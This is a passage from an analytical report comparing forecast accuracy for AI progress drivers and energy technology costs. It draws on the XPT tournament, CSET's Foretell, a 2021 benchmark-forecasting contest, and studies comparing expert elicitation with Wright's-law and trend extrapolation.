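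Across all 69 questions, the crowd's overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced. It underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated compute and publications. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, by an amount that chance could explain. When the crowd expected too much progress, its forecasts tended to be badly wrong. In those cases, the outcome was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median. For a well-calibrated crowd, the higher band would be four times as likely as the lower one.

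The crowd as a whole did only a little better than a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely, which would score zero. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead.

The results for benchmarks and other measures differ in direction, but they don't show that either kind was easier to forecast. They may also be out of date, since most of the questions closed before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto doubts that some of the measures, including supercomputer capacity, had much to do with AI progress.

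A proper test would require many more questions. Suppose 70 percent of driver outcomes fall inside forecasters' 50 percent ranges, but only 50 percent of capability outcomes do. Researchers would need about 90 independent questions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Fewer than ten of the resolved questions here cover AI training compute, training cost or developers' revenue, and one boom pushed nearly all of their outcomes in the same direction.

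### Experts and superforecasters

Across the XPT's 38 resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters had almost the same accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

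The groups appear from the table to have made different errors despite their similar scores. The table lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for the four AI tests, and the median forecasts for the other questions.

| XPT question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
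| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Largest training cost by 2024 | $35m | $60m | About $178m |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

In every row, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate on all five AI questions, where progress was fast, and less accurate on the two green technology questions, where it was slow. For direct air capture, a deployment question, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Experts may expect more of the technologies they study, or people who expect much of a technology may be more likely to study it.

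If this pattern holds generally, which group forecasts a driver better will depend on whether the driver's growth speeds up or slows down, and the planner does not know that in advance. In LEAP, experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, but where they differ, the experts again tend to expect more progress. The superforecasters' caution would be an advantage if AI investment fell sharply, but no resolved question yet covers such a period.

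The results of a forecasting contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021 are harder to interpret. Professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, MMLU and other benchmarks for the following years. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters had not.

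*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead concludes from the contest and its 2023 sequel that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different years or different experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey, conducted a few months before ChatGPT appeared, in which machine-learning researchers expected AI to need years to write a good school history essay. Those researchers answered a long questionnaire once, whereas contest participants have a reason to study each benchmark's history, so the effort people put in may matter as much as whether they are experts or forecasters.

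A good record on short-term questions also does not show whom to trust about distant effects. In the XPT, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of forecasters held similar views on these risks to the least accurate quarter.

### Panels against extrapolation

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared XPT participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

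The questions favoured both rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where a forecast of little change is hard to beat. The size of the largest training run is neither, so the result may not apply to it. Still, the result shows that a panel's forecast needs to be compared with a trend line, because readers can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether the experts improved on the trend.

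Foretell's crowd did better against extrapolation. CSET compared its forecasts with a statistical projection on the 16 metrics that had resolved, measuring each error as a share of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. The crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was clearly closer on nine metrics, the projection on two, and five were ties. If the two methods were equally good, the 11 metrics without ties would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 6.5 percent of the time by chance. (CSET's table gives one projection error as 0.5 where its other figures imply 0.9. The average of 0.54 is correct only with 0.9.)

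Most of the crowd's advantage over the projection came from the three metrics that departed furthest from the trend: remote jobs for software engineers, visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional abilities, and news articles about privacy and security. On these, the projection's average error was 1.4, against about 0.4 for the crowd. On the other 13 metrics, the averages were 0.35 and 0.25. The pandemic probably explains the changes in remote work and visas. Forecasters knew about it, but a projection fitted to earlier data could not reflect it.

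The crowd had no advantage over the projection on the metrics closest to an AI driver. Five metrics tracked funding for start-ups, private technology companies and facial-recognition companies, and the Pentagon's grants and contracts for AI. The crowd's average error on these was 0.30 and the projection's was 0.28. For private technology funding, the crowd expected a rise above the trend, but funding fell below it. CSET urges caution because the sample is small and because forecasters could see part of the relevant data for some questions while these were still open. When it used earlier forecasts to recalculate results for questions where this risk was greatest, it found no important difference.

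Forecasts of energy technology costs can be tested over a longer period. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past expert forecasts with those that statistical models would have produced from the data available at the time. It checked both against observed 2019 costs for six technologies.

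The models were of two kinds. One follows Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The other follows Wright's law, under which they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

*cost = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)⁻ᵇ*

Here *C₀* is the cost when cumulative production was *Q₀*, *Q* is cumulative production to date, and *b* measures how quickly producers learn. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, three doublings (an eightfold increase) reduce them by 49 percent.

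The models did better than the experts overall. Their medians were closer to the observed costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But both underestimated progress on almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market changes transformed the energy sector in ways that neither set of forecasts accounted for.

The models in this comparison were simple and relied on data. More elaborate models can do much worse if their builders assume that progress will slow. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar power costs for 2010 to 2020 from large energy-economy models. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year. Over ten years, costs would fall 23 percent at the average projected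 rate, compared with 80 percent at the actual rate. The assumptions in such models are also judgements, and here they produced much worse forecasts than extrapolating past prices would have.

AI's drivers lack the decades of cost data that make these simple methods work for solar panels. This matters for the XPT's question on training costs, where extrapolation gives very different forecasts depending on the starting cost. Hadshar cites an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022. Applying this rate to $10 million in October 2022, which one XPT team thought typical, gives a forecast of about $115 million for the end of 2024. That is closer to $178 million than either group's median. Starting instead from the $50 million that GPT-4 had probably cost by August 2022 gives about $700 million, which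 is roughly four times too high unless a more expensive run remained secret.

The extrapolation from $10 million would have been accurate only because two errors offset each other: its starting value was too low, and its growth rate was too high for those two years. Somebody inside OpenAI could have corrected the first error, and an expert who knew how quickly developers could obtain chips might have corrected the second. A panel without either kind of knowledge would have been more accurate if it had extended the trend than if it had assumed, as the superforecasters did, that the trend was about to end.
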